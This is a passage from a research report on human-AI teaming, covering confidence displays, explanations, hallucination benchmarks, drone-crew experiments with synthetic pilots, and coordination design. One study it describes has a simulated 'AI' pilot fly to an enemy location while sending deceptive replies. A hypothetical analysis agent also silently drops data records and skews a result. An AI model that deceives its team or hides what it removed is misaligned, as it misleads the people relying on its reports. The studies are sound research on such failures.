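This could help explain why, in an experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, displaying confidence scores calibrated people's trust but did not make their decisions more accurate. Palod and colleagues, who summarise the experiment, instead attribute the result to people being unable to tell right answers from wrong ones with the same score. In medicine, however, a 2020 study by Tschandl and others, cited in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), found that AI assistance with confidence scores led to more accurate diagnoses than assistance without them. Clinicians may benefit more because they can fall back on their own expertise when the score is low.

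Language models raise the further question of what the number should describe, since one answer can contain many claims. Villavicencio and colleagues had 192 people answer eight hard medical questions with the help of prepared answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. Participants could also search the web or follow links. One group saw no uncertainty information, and each of the others saw one kind of display:

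| Display | Effect compared with no display |
|---|---|
| One score for the whole answer | Lower confidence in one's own answer; no rise in agreement with the AI |
| Diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning | The same, and less checking of outside sources |
| Colour on each word, darker where the model had found the word less probable | More agreement with the AI |

None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The word colours show how predictable each word was to the model, not whether the sentence is true, and a few dark words may make the rest of an answer look safe. The result for the diagram is more worrying, because it was meant to encourage caution but led participants to check outside sources less, and those sources were their best chance of spotting wrong answers. However, GPT-4o mini is a small, old model, and the researchers deliberately kept its confidence scores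 even where it was overconfident. Better scores might have helped more.

### Explanations

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared explanations of an AI's verdict, explanations of its uncertainty, and no explanation, with about 200 participants. The type of explanation made no difference to their confidence or to how much they said they relied on the AI, though many designers have hoped that seeing the reasons for a bad answer would help people spot it. On a seven-point scale, participants were about 0.25 points more confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low, but only 0.14 points more confident when its advice was right than when it was wrong.

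Palod and colleagues ran a more demanding test. They recruited 125 high-school graduates, who had studied enough science to follow an explanation but not enough to solve problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, of which four were right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. One group of 25 saw only the answers. The others also saw the model's full reasoning trace (the text it generates before answering), a summary of that trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. The researchers' figures imply these acceptance rates:

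| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Argument for | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

The argument for the answer mostly made people more willing to accept what the AI said. The reasoning trace did too, though much more when the AI was right than when it was wrong. Only the arguments for and against led people to accept more right answers and clearly fewer wrong ones, and Palod and colleagues conclude that only this format helps people tell the two apart. Their data are too limited to support that conclusion. The full trace produced the same share of correct judgments as the arguments for and against, and with 200 judgments per group, differences of five points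 could easily arise by chance.

The choice between the two formats also depends on how accurate the AI is. Suppose the AI was right 80 percent of the time, and the rates at which people accepted right and wrong answers stayed the same. They would then judge about 70 percent of its answers correctly with the full trace and 65 percent with arguments for and against. Accepting every answer would do better than either, at 80 percent. A format that helps people reject a poor system's wrong answers can therefore also lead them to reject right answers from a strong system.

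Earlier work also suggests that explanations mainly persuade people to accept an AI's answers. Palod and colleagues cite research by Bansal and others in which explanations raised agreement with an AI whether or not it was correct. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and others in which longer explanations made the 301 participants more confident in a language model's answers but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

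Some kinds of explanation do seem to help people decide case by case whether to rely on an AI. In another experiment by Kim and others that Palod and colleagues cite, explanations increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike, while sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong ones. *AI, Take the Wheel* found that explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching between one's own answer and the AI's by 12 percent. It also cites a 2023 study by Vasconcelos and others in which people relied on an AI more sensibly when explanations showed where and why it might fail. These explanations all give the person something to check. For example, a photographer can check "you can read the number plate in the lower left corner" by looking at the picture, but can't check "the picture is sharp because the drone was at the right height"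 that way.

### Deciding first and learning the errors

Designers can also hold back the AI's answer until the person has committed to one. The person then forms an opinion without the AI's influence, and any disagreement between them is visible. This is a cognitive forcing function, a technique that makes people think before they accept a recommendation. *AI, Take the Wheel* reports that Buçinca and others showed in 2021 that such techniques reduce overreliance. That doesn't establish that people became better at choosing when to rely on the AI, because blind scepticism also reduces overreliance. Palod and colleagues cite research by Bo and others in which several interventions made people rely less on bad advice from language models but failed to improve appropriate reliance overall.

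*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) shows that underreliance can persist when people answer before seeing the AI's answer. Participants got 37.0 percent of the questions right on their own and 49.8 percent after seeing the AI's answers. The researchers had told them that the AI had previously been right about 76 percent of the time. If it did equally well on these questions, participants gained only about a third of what they could have gained by accepting all its answers. Explanations shown afterwards raised their confidence but not their accuracy. Everyone answered first, so the experiment can't show whether answering first caused the underreliance. But in this task, any remedy that only made people accept fewer of the AI's answers would have made the results worse.

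The participants seem to have used their own confidence as a guide. Each point of confidence in their first answer lowered the odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer by about 42 percent, so someone who would otherwise have switched half the time would switch about 37 percent of the time. Relying on confidence in this way works well for people who are usually right when they feel sure. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* describes a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject advice they should have accepted. It also cites work by Ma and others in which people with better calibrated self-confidence relied on AI more rationally and got better results. A photographer may therefore benefit as much from learning how often their own first judgments are wrong as from learning about the AI's mistakes.

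Training people on a system's errors is, at least in principle, the most direct way to improve their choices case by case. The photographer, for instance, could learn that the AI misjudges pictures taken through haze. The Marvin game supports this, at least for simple and consistent errors. Villavicencio and colleagues list onboarding about an AI's limitations among the established approaches to calibrating trust. However, the training has to cover specific weaknesses, because the participants who knew about the 76 percent still didn't know which answers to accept. The errors also have to be regular enough for someone to describe.

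### How current models fail, and how often they admit ignorance

Today's language models often make irregular errors. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be right on every repeated try and close variant of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text. This is a problem for a crew that wants a model to judge its photographs.

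These failure rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers built the exam from questions that at least one model in a test panel had already got wrong. Still, it is unsafe to assume that a model that can do research-level mathematics can also count mugs, though people would expect this of a colleague. One correct answer is also weak evidence that the model will answer the same question correctly again.

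Asking an AI system the same question again can expose inconsistent failures. If a question has a single right answer and four attempts at it disagree, at least one attempt is wrong and the user knows to investigate. Some methods estimate a language model's uncertainty by comparing repeated answers in this way. The check is easy, but it misses any mistake that the model makes every time.

A model can also answer "I don't know." Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, launched a benchmark of this ability called AA-Omniscience, with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. The firm argues that ordinary grading rewards guessing. If wrong answers lose no points, a guess with a one in ten chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. AA-Omniscience deducts points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one earns,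 guessing earns points on average only when the guess is more likely right than wrong.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. A rate of 50 percent therefore does not mean that half the model's answers are wrong. The results for three models in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published in October, imply roughly the following for every 100 questions:

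| Model | Hallucination rate | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Share of full answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58 | 5 | 37 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65 | 17 | 17 | 21% |

Opus gives the most correct answers of the three, but 17 of its roughly 82 answers are wrong, and its user has to find them. Argon answers only about half of the questions but is nearly always right when it does. Like a navigator's hesitation, its refusals show the person when to look elsewhere. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, Opus scores slightly higher than Argon (48 points against 46). If a wrong answer loses twice as many, Argon is well ahead (44 against 31). Carbon scores higher than both under either rule. A crew that can look up a missing fact in a minute, but would lose a flight because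 of a false one, should prefer a model that often declines to answer.

Progress on this measure has been uneven. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate had fallen from 92 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra. The October figure for GPT-6 Astra was 50 percent. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, although only one model answered more of the factual questions correctly than GPT-6.2 Astra did.

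## How do teams coordinate with few words, and what happened when one member was a machine?

A navigator can tell the pilot the height limit for the next target when the pilot asks, or just before the pilot needs it. *Adaptive Team Coordination* (Entin and Serfaty, 1999) defines answering a request as explicit coordination and anticipating the need as implicit coordination. Researchers also call the two pulling and pushing information. "Implicit" is slightly misleading, because the navigator still has to say something. Some researchers reserve the term for teams that act together without overt communication, so two studies of implicit coordination may have measured different things.

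### Why busy crews stop asking

A request interrupts one person and leaves another waiting. Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016) report in *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* that in drone crews using text chat, a message waited 10.5 seconds on average before its recipient opened it, so a question and its answer together went unopened for about 21 seconds. Crews with shorter delays performed better. Requests disrupt a crew most when it is busiest, because the person who knows the answer has little time to give it.

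*The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance* (Green, 1994) summarises the Navy research as showing that teams coordinate explicitly when stress is low and implicitly as it rises. In one technique for making this shift, the officer in charge periodically describes the situation, and the others then report only what differs from that description. In a drone crew, the navigator could read out the limits for the next three targets during a quiet stretch and speak again only if a limit changed.

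The anticipation ratio, which measures the balance between pushing and pulling, is the amount of information members give divided by the amount they request. If a crew passes on 30 pieces of information during a mission and makes 10 requests, each of which gets one answer, the ratio is 3, and members volunteered 20 of the 30 pieces. If they make only 5 requests on the next mission and still pass on 30 pieces, the ratio rises to 6. A ratio of 1 would mean that nobody volunteered anything. Definitions vary, and Butchibabu and colleagues (2016) describe a version that counts all communications in the numerator, including requests, which would give the first mission a ratio of 4.

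Useless messages also raise the ratio, as when a pilot announces the drone's height every ten seconds. In *Implicit Coordination Strategies for Effective Team Communication*, Butchibabu and colleagues studied which kinds of pushing are useful. Thirteen teams of four searched a simulated building for coloured blocks, unable to see one another and limited to messages from a menu. When the blocks had to arrive in a mixed order of colours, the five fastest teams sent more messages about their next goal, relative to messages about what had just happened, than the five slowest (*p* = .039). Ten teams from the two ends of a group of thirteen are thin evidence, but the result is plausible, since teammates can plan around "I'm fetching the red block" and mostly can't around "I'm in room B2".

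Implicit coordination may improve performance, or good teams may simply have less to ask. Stout and colleagues found in *Planning, shared mental models, and coordinated performance* (1999) that effective planning made team members' mental models more similar, let them communicate efficiently under high workload and improved their coordinated performance. When workload rose, the way they communicated also had its own effect on coordination.

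Entin and Serfaty trained teams to shift from explicit to implicit coordination. The trained teams improved and outperformed a control group. Green describes a Navy experiment with such training, designed by Entin's company, in which officers ran a simulated warship's combat centre through calm and stressful scenarios. The training helped there too, but Green found no conclusive effect of stress on performance. The experiment therefore supports the training more than the theory that implicit coordination protects a team under stress. The training also taught members to monitor and help one another, which could account for some of the gain.

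The usual explanation of implicit coordination is that team members hold similar mental models and so can foresee one another's needs. Hoeft (2006), in *Investigating The Mechanisms That Drive Implicit Coordination In Teams*, tested this with 60 pairs who planned routes for an unmanned aircraft and an unmanned ground vehicle. The quality of a person's own model of the task predicted whether that person began to coordinate implicitly better than did the actual similarity of the partners' models or their belief that the models were similar. For example, a navigator who understands aerial photography knows that a photographer will want warning of a sharp turn, whether or not they think about the task in the same way.

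Similarity did matter in combination with what pairs believed about it, since pairs who were wrong about whether they agreed tended to communicate more. Hoeft's result is fairly encouraging for designers, because it is easier to give a machine a good model of the task than to make its model resemble a person's.

### Is team cognition knowledge or conversation?

The rival to the shared-knowledge view is interactive team cognition, a theory that Nancy Cooke and three colleagues published in 2013. According to this theory, a team's thinking lies in what its members do together. *Team Cognition as Interaction* (Cooke, 2015) describes team cognition as an activity that takes place in a rich context and that researchers have to measure at the level of the team. On this view, when the navigator warns of a height limit, the photographer objects and the pilot proposes a compromise, that exchange is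 the team's thinking and not just evidence of thinking that happened elsewhere.

Three people may know everything they need between them and still fail to photograph the target because the pilot got the height limit after the drone had flown past. In one study from Cooke's laboratory, 20 human crews got better at the task over five missions, but neither the similarity nor the accuracy of their knowledge networks changed reliably between the first mission and the last, so something other than this kind of knowledge must have improved. The test was weak, though, because a mistake in the list of concepts forced the researchers to drop some of the ratings.

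*Team coordination dynamics* (Gorman, Amazeen and Cooke, 2010) compared crews that had stayed together with crews whose members had little history with one another. The mixed crews adapted better to unexpected changes. If coordination depended mainly on shared knowledge, the intact crews should have had the advantage. However, people who change crews may learn more about how others work, so knowledge could still explain the result.

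The best evidence that team cognition is more than interaction is the meta-analysis by DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus. It found that measures of team cognition, mostly of members' knowledge, explained differences in performance that team process and cohesion did not. But team process was often measured with questionnaires, which may miss much of the interaction between members, so unrecorded interaction could account for those differences.

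This dispute is partly about words. Both sides accept that knowledge affects performance through what members do, but they disagree about whether to measure and train the knowledge or the actions. The interactive approach has a clear practical advantage in mixed teams, because a message log covers the machine and the people in the same way. However, Josten (2026) warns in *Team cognition in remote maritime operations* that interaction is not automatically cognition, and counts it as such only if it carries task content that another member takes up. Among the 20 crews, those that sent more messages tended to score slightly lower (*r* = −.34), but with so few crews this could be chance.

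### The laboratory's drone crew

The same laboratory ran the best-known experiments on replacing one crew member with a machine. Its simulated ground station has the three roles that this report uses as its running example. The crew communicates by text chat and photographs a series of targets, usually 11 or 12, in missions of up to 40 minutes.

Each good picture needs three exchanges in order. The navigator gives the pilot information about the next target, including any limits on speed and height. The pilot and the photographer negotiate a speed and height that suit the camera. The photographer then gives feedback on whether the picture was good, which tells the others they can move on. A coordination score, κ (kappa), describes the timing:

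κ = (*F* − *I*) / (*F* − *N*)

*I*, *N* and *F* are the times of the information, the negotiation and the feedback. If they come at minutes 2, 4 and 6, κ is (6 − 2) / (6 − 4) = 2. If the navigator is late and the information comes at minute 5, after the negotiation, κ falls to 0.5. The researchers are more interested in how κ varies from one target to the next than in any single value.

The results below use two performance scores. The mission score starts at 1,000 and falls when the crew misses targets, takes good pictures slowly or spends time with alarms showing. Target processing efficiency starts at 1,000 for each target and falls by one point for every second the drone spends in the target area, and by 200 for a bad or missing picture. A crew that circles a lot before getting its pictures can therefore have a good mission score but poor target processing efficiency.

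### A human pilot described as a machine

In the earliest of the three experiments, all the pilots were human volunteers in a separate room. The researchers told the navigator and photographer in ten crews that the pilot was a synthetic agent, and in ten others that the pilot was a person working elsewhere. Any difference between the groups would come only from their beliefs about the pilot.

In an early report, *Issues Relevant for Synthetic Teammate*, Cooke and Myers (2013) observed that people ignored the supposed machine and wrote to it tersely. The full data are less clear. Cooke and colleagues found almost identical mission scores (about 259 with a "human" pilot and 256 with a "synthetic" one) and no reliable difference in the number of messages or the ratings of team process. Crews with the supposed machine made 696 suggestions to one another, nearly all from the navigator and photographer,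 against 511 in the other crews, but the average difference was not statistically significant. Cooke and colleagues interpret this as a wish to control the automation. The same people found the work less demanding by the last mission and liked their pilot more.

Demir, McNeese and Cooke (2018) reach a more negative conclusion in *The Impact of Perceived Autonomous Agents on Dynamic Team Behaviors*. They report that crews who believed the pilot was human performed better and planned more, and that believing it was a machine made it harder to anticipate teammates' needs. The two accounts probably differ because they emphasise different measures. Crews who thought the pilot was a machine matched the others on mission score but processed targets less efficiently.

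It is also unclear how many crews believed the pilot was synthetic, even though the experiment was meant to measure the effects of that belief. When the researchers asked afterwards whether people had ever suspected that the pilot was human, 90 percent of those with the "synthetic" pilot said yes. The question was leading, so the true figure may be much lower.

All the crews, whatever they believed, learned to volunteer more information. Status updates rose over the five missions, while questions about others' status fell from 12.5 to 8.3 per mission, though this decline was not statistically significant. The next experiment looked for the same pattern in crews with a real machine.

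### A program, a novice and an expert in the pilot's seat

Thirty crews took part. In ten, the pilot was another untrained volunteer. In another ten, the pilot was an experimenter who flew well and followed a script for asking for and passing on information at the right moments. In the last ten, the pilot was a program built on ACT-R, a general computer model of human memory, perception and action. The program had about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words.

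The program's ability to use language was still fragile. The researchers gave people message templates that, for example, put the target's name, its type and each restriction in separate sentences. They also asked people to avoid abbreviations and spelling mistakes, because the program was unlikely to recognise "haere" as "H-area". In four missions the program stopped interacting, so the researchers estimated the missing scores statistically.

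| Average | Program as pilot | Novice pilot | Experimenter as pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Target processing efficiency | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Rating of team process (1 to 5) | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Inquiries, first to last mission | 5.5 to 5.8 | 14.2 to 7.4 | 17.9 to 12.7 |

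Crews with the program had a mission score about half a standard deviation higher than novice crews, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = .178), and ten crews on each side are too few to confirm or rule out a gap of that size. The program crews' scores fell from the first mission to the last, while those of the experimenter's crews rose over the first four.

The program's crews scored reliably lower than the novice crews on target processing efficiency. The gap was 46 points, which is what a crew would lose by spending 46 more seconds at every target, or by failing to get a good picture at about one more target in four. The experimenter's crews were best on both scores, and their odds of coping with unexpected events, such as a new target, were about four times those of the novice crews.

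The program's trouble seems to have been in working with people. In 120 test runs with simple software partners it had scored 889, well above the human average, but with human partners it scored only 608. It could handle its own part of the task and request what it needed, but it was poor at detecting when the others needed something from it.

The counts only partly support Cooke and colleagues' conclusion that crews with the program pulled more information than they pushed. These crews gave fewer status updates and repeated more requests, and their inquiries did not decline with practice, whereas the other crews' did. But they made the fewest inquiries at the start, and on the averages above, they gave about as many updates per inquiry as the novice crews did by the end. People working with the program still volunteered information, but less of it, perhaps because writing to the program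 was laborious. The figures are for whole crews, so the program itself may have failed to send some of the missing updates.

On the podcast Mindworks, Cooke recalls good teams that talked less than poor ones because they spoke only about the important parts of a situation. In this experiment, though, the best crews were those with the experimenter, and they gave the most updates and, at first, asked the most questions. The experimenter's questions probably taught the two novices what the pilot would need and when, and the novices could have learned this without any explanation. This is the most useful result for a designer, since one member's timing seems to have improved the whole crew's. However, the experimenter also flew better than the novices, so timing may not account for all of the improvement.

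### When the equipment or the pilot fails

In the remaining experiment, discussed earlier for its results on trust, a hidden experimenter played the "synthetic" pilot. Crews had to deal with the pilot's own errors (autonomy failures), displays that showed the pilot or the photographer wrong information (automation failures), and a cyberattack in the last of the ten missions.

Crews generally improved over the ten missions, sending more information without being asked and requesting less. As they gained experience, they overcame more of the automation failures but fewer of the autonomy failures, and they coped badly with the cyberattack. One likely reason is that when a display is faulty, another crew member can supply the right figure, but when the pilot fails, the crew has lost the member it would normally ask and has to notice that plausible messages are wrong.

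A later study, *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate* (Bhatti, Demir and colleagues, 2021), used the same task to examine who volunteers information to whom. Thirty crews flew one normal mission and then four with failures. In some of these failures, the "AI" pilot flew to an enemy location while sending deceptive replies. The pilot was again a hidden experimenter, whose script never included volunteering information. People still volunteered more information once the failures began, and the navigator volunteered more to the pilot than anyone did to anyone else. The photographer's messages to the pilot also increased, but the increase was not quite statistically significant (*p* = .060).

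People will volunteer information to a partner that doesn't volunteer any itself, at least when the partner clearly can't do its job without it. Bhatti and colleagues found that pushing information was associated with higher trust between the two people but not with higher trust in the pilot. They concede that some messages may have been reactions to visible trouble rather than anticipation. The failures always came after the normal mission, so practice may explain part of the rise.

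### Neither rigid nor erratic

The researchers also examined the rhythm of each crew's messages. They recorded who wrote in each minute and calculated determinism, the share of the record made up of recurring sequences. Determinism is high if the navigator, pilot and photographer write in the same order at every target, and low if anyone may write at any time. In the experiment with the program, determinism was 52 percent in one example crew with the program, 34 percent in one with a novice and 47 percent in one with the experimenter. The researchers describe the program's crews in general as rigid, the novices' as unstable and the experimenter's as in between, or "metastable".

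Moderately stable crews should do best because they can leave their routine and return to it. A crew needs enough regularity for the photographer to know roughly when the pilot will want to discuss the height. But if a new target appears, the usual order no longer works, and somebody has to speak out of turn. A rigid crew carries on as before, while the members of an erratic crew never had a pattern to anticipate. David (2026) cites similar evidence from human teams, in which experts reorganised their turn-taking after a disruption faster than novices did.

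The evidence that moderate stability works best is weaker than the explanation for it. It comes largely from comparing three kinds of crew that also differed in many other ways, above all in the pilot's skill. Moderate stability may be a result of skilled coordination, in which case forcing a crew into that rhythm would achieve little. A crew can also appear rigid because silence is very predictable. In the example crew with the program, high determinism came partly from stretches when nobody wrote anything.

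Not all earlier results from all-human crews fit either. Gorman and colleagues found that more stable crews overcame more of the unexpected events, and saw no sign of a point beyond which stability did harm. In *Using Team Communication to Understand Team Cognition*, Cooke and others found that high-performing crews developed stable patterns, while crews that worked apart, had a heavy workload or lost a communication channel showed more variable and adaptive ones. These studies did not all measure the same thing, since the stability of κ over a series of targets is different from the predictability of who writes when. Building a target value of either into a machine teammate would be a mistake, but a sudden change in a crew's usual rhythm may still be a useful warning that something has gone wrong.

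### What depended on the program

Some of these results are specific to a program from the 2010s. A current language model would understand "haere" and most abbreviations, so people could write to it as they write to each other. If crews with the program sent fewer updates because the messages were awkward, that part of the problem should largely disappear. The four missions in which the program went silent are not evidence about machine partners in general.

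Timing is less likely to stop mattering. A pilot who can discuss aerial photography fluently may still send the photographer a height after the drone has left the target, or interrupt the navigator in the middle of replanning. Fluency could also lead to too many messages. The ACT-R program sent too little information unprompted, whereas GPT-5.2 in the basket-matching game confirmed almost everything, and in a drone crew each needless message would take someone's attention. What an agent needs to be able to do to time its messages well is a separate design question.

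One member's habits change how the others communicate, and this mechanism seems the most likely to carry over. It appeared with a weak program as pilot and, in the opposite direction, with a skilled person, so it does not depend on the pilot being a machine. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a 2026 review, also finds that adding an AI teammate changes how people coordinate and does not automatically improve a team's results.

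The effects of believing that a teammate is a machine are harder to predict. No program took part in the experiment on belief, so a program's limited language cannot explain the results. But participants based their idea of a synthetic pilot on the software they knew, and people who talk to language models every day may expect more of such a pilot or plan with it more readily. A useful new experiment would give every crew the same language-model pilot and separately vary whether people believe it is a machine and whether it volunteers information before they ask.

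## What must an AI agent do for people to coordinate with it?

The ACT-R program could fly its part of a drone mission, but it often missed what its crewmates needed from it. More than a decade earlier, Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004) had described what such machines lack in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*. They argued that joint activity has at least four requirements: participants must agree to work together, be able to predict one another, be able to direct one another, and maintain common ground. The paper reports no experiment, so its list is best read as informed hypotheses.

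### Ten challenges

Klein and colleagues present the challenges one after another, but they fit fairly well under the four requirements:

| Requirement | Challenges | What this asks of a software pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement to work together | Accept joint goals and a role; negotiate goals; keep the costs of coordination down | Warn the crew before it becomes unable to fly its part; point out when two goals conflict |
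| Mutual predictability | Behave predictably; model the others' intentions and actions | Approach similar targets in similar ways; notice that the navigator has fallen behind |
| Directability | Take direction; plan collaboratively | Accept a new height limit in mid-flight; treat its route as a draft |
| Common ground | Reveal its status and intentions; interpret others' signals; help manage attention | Show the height it will fly to next; treat a long pause as a possible sign of trouble; mention only changes that matter |

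Klein and colleagues call this agreement the Basic Compact, and it is usually unspoken. Each party gives up some short-term goals for the team, corrects misunderstandings it detects, and gives notice before dropping out. For example, a driver rushing someone to hospital may break the rules of the road but turn on the hazard lights to warn other drivers not to expect normal behaviour. Klein and colleagues thought that no foreseeable automation could enter fully into such an agreement, and compared future agents to a young child or a novice. A designer can still require software to give notice of failure, whether or not it can "accept" a goal.

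Adapting to a partner can make an agent less predictable. For example, a software pilot might pick the short route its navigator usually prefers on a day when the navigator wants a long one. Klein and colleagues warn that people may then hesitate to adapt to the agent in return. If both do adapt, each may adjust to how the other used to behave. The navigator might start sending height limits earlier because the software turns early, while the software learns to turn later because the navigator used to be slow.

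To make an agent directable, Klein and colleagues recommend policies, which are explicit limits, such as "stay above 150 metres over the town", that people can change without rewriting the agent's code. Policies also make the agent more predictable in the situations they cover. People can give language models such limits in ordinary words, which is far more convenient than anything available in 2004, but a model can misinterpret them or fail to follow them. If a breach would be dangerous, the limit should also be built into the flight controls.

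People have to work to maintain common ground even when they all have the same information. At an Army exercise that Klein and colleagues observed, a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander couldn't tell whether one of his staff had noticed it, so he called to make sure. Automation can make coordination harder still, and airline pilots have sometimes been baffled about what a highly automated flight system was doing, why, and what it would do next. People often work out what a colleague is thinking by imagining themselves in the colleague's place, but Klein and colleagues warn that this seldom works with machines. Because language models write like people, they probably make this habit harder to resist.

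An agent also has to judge when to alert people. Klein and colleagues give the example of automation that compensates for ice on a wing without telling the crew. The crew may learn of the problem only when the automation reaches its limit and hands over control of an aircraft that is already difficult to fly. The usual remedy is an alarm at a fixed threshold, which tends to sound too early or too late.

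Suppose the software pilot is using 60 percent of its control range to hold the drone level, the alarm sounds at 80 percent, and a person needs three minutes to take over. If the figure rises by 5 points a minute, the alarm sounds four minutes before the limit, which is enough, but at 20 points a minute it sounds only one minute before. If the figure settles at 85 percent on a windy day, the alarm keeps sounding although nothing is about to fail. A better rule compares the time left with the time the crew needs, but to apply it the software needs some model of the crew.

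### Working out who depends on whom

While the ten challenges apply to human-agent teams in general, coactive design, a method Matthew Johnson and colleagues set out in full in 2014, helps a designer work out which signals and controls a particular job needs. The designer breaks the job into steps and asks who could do each step, how reliably, and who could help. Some help is essential, as when only the navigator knows the height limit. Other help is optional but makes the work faster or more reliable, as when the photographer notices an early descent.

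The designer then decides which of these dependencies to support and works out what each one requires. Observability means members can see the relevant parts of one another's work and situation. Predictability means they can foresee one another's actions well enough to plan around them. Directability means they can influence what the others do. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, had already called for observability and directability, and they counted seeing what the machine would do next as part of observability.

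An older approach, function allocation, assigns each step to a person or a machine. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues list it among many earlier attempts to design team-like cooperation and argue for centring design on interdependence instead. Lindley and colleagues mention a scientific team in which an agent writes the analysis code and a statistician reviews the result. Function allocation could stop at assigning the coding to the agent and the review to the statistician.

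Suppose that team wants to know whether a new camera gives drone crews more usable pictures. It has data from 200 flights with each camera, and each camera produced usable pictures on 140 of them. But the height sensor failed on 40 of the new camera's flights, and only 12 of those produced usable pictures. If the agent's code drops flights with no height reading, the new camera succeeds on 128 of the remaining 160 flights, so it appears to be better, at 80 percent against 70 percent. The code runs without an error and the arithmetic is right, but the apparent advantage comes entirely from one line that removes incomplete records.

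A coactive analysis of the job might look like this:

| Step | Who depends on whom | Observability | Predictability | Directability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the comparison | The agent needs the statistician's decision | The question and the planned test are in writing | The agent keeps to that test after seeing the results | The statistician can change the test before the code runs |
| Clean the data | The statistician needs the agent's record of what it removed | The agent lists dropped flights by camera and reason | It treats similar gaps alike | The statistician can restore flights and rerun this step |
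| Run the analysis | The agent can do this alone, but help makes it more reliable | The statistician can see intermediate results | The agent flags any departure from the plan | The statistician can stop or change the run |
| Review the result | The statistician needs to know where the agent was unsure | The agent lists its assumptions and failed attempts | The list has the same form every time | The statistician can ask for a rerun under other assumptions |

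If the agent reports that its code dropped 40 flights, all with the new camera, the statistician knows where to look. Predictability also saves effort, because a statistician who can count on the agent to list exclusions doesn't need to search every line of code for hidden ones. Simply dividing the work into coding and checking overlooks the agent's dependence on the statistician. If nobody has decided which comparison to make, the agent has to guess.

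The method relies on the designer foreseeing the agent's steps, but a language-model agent often chooses its own. The designer can partly solve this by attaching requirements to types of events rather than to particular steps. For example, "Report every removal of data" applies whenever the agent removes data.

### Skilled players that make poor partners

Designers can write such requirements into a scripted agent, but an agent that learns by trial and error gets its habits from whoever it practises with. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) studied this effect in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, using a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks carry onions to a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve as many bowls as they can in a limited time. The kitchens are cramped, so the cooks must also stay out of each other's way.

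Some agents learned by playing with copies of themselves, and others by playing with a program that imitated recordings of people. The first group scored very well with their copies but much worse with people. The second group did better with people than the first on average over five kitchens, though the size of the advantage varied.

For example, suppose the cooks can circle a counter in either direction, and they serve a soup worth 20 points only if both go the same way. Two copies of an agent can settle on anticlockwise and score 20 every time, so more practice together would not reveal a problem. But if people go clockwise 70 percent of the time, the same agent averages 0.3 × 20 = 6 points with them, while an agent that always goes clockwise averages 14.

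A person's mistakes are less of a problem for an agent in competitive games than in cooperative ones. When one player's gain is the other's loss, an agent with the best possible strategy is guaranteed a certain average result against any opponent, and the opponent's mistakes can raise that result but not lower it. An agent that counts on a perfect teammate has no such guarantee, because its partner's unexpected move may ruin the plan for both of them.

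Later researchers trained agents to be better partners without using recordings of people. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained a group of agents separately so that they developed different habits, and kept earlier, less skilled versions of each. A final agent practised with all of them. In a study with 114 people, it scored higher than agents that had practised with copies of themselves or with an imitation of human play, and people preferred it as a partner. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) had agents practise only with copies of themselves, but in a very large number of kitchen layouts. This also made them better partners for people, probably because no single routine works in every kitchen. Variety in training helps, but office work is much harder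 to cover than a kitchen with a handful of possible actions.

In the card game Hanabi, players can see everyone's cards except their own and have to play cards in the right order. They can give only a limited number of hints about colour and number, so a useful hint conveys more than its literal content. For example, "this card is red" may mean "play it now". In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had 29 people play with two AI partners. One followed rules written by programmers, and the other had learned through Other-Play, a method that discourages arbitrary private codes, such as using "red" to mean "discard your oldest card".

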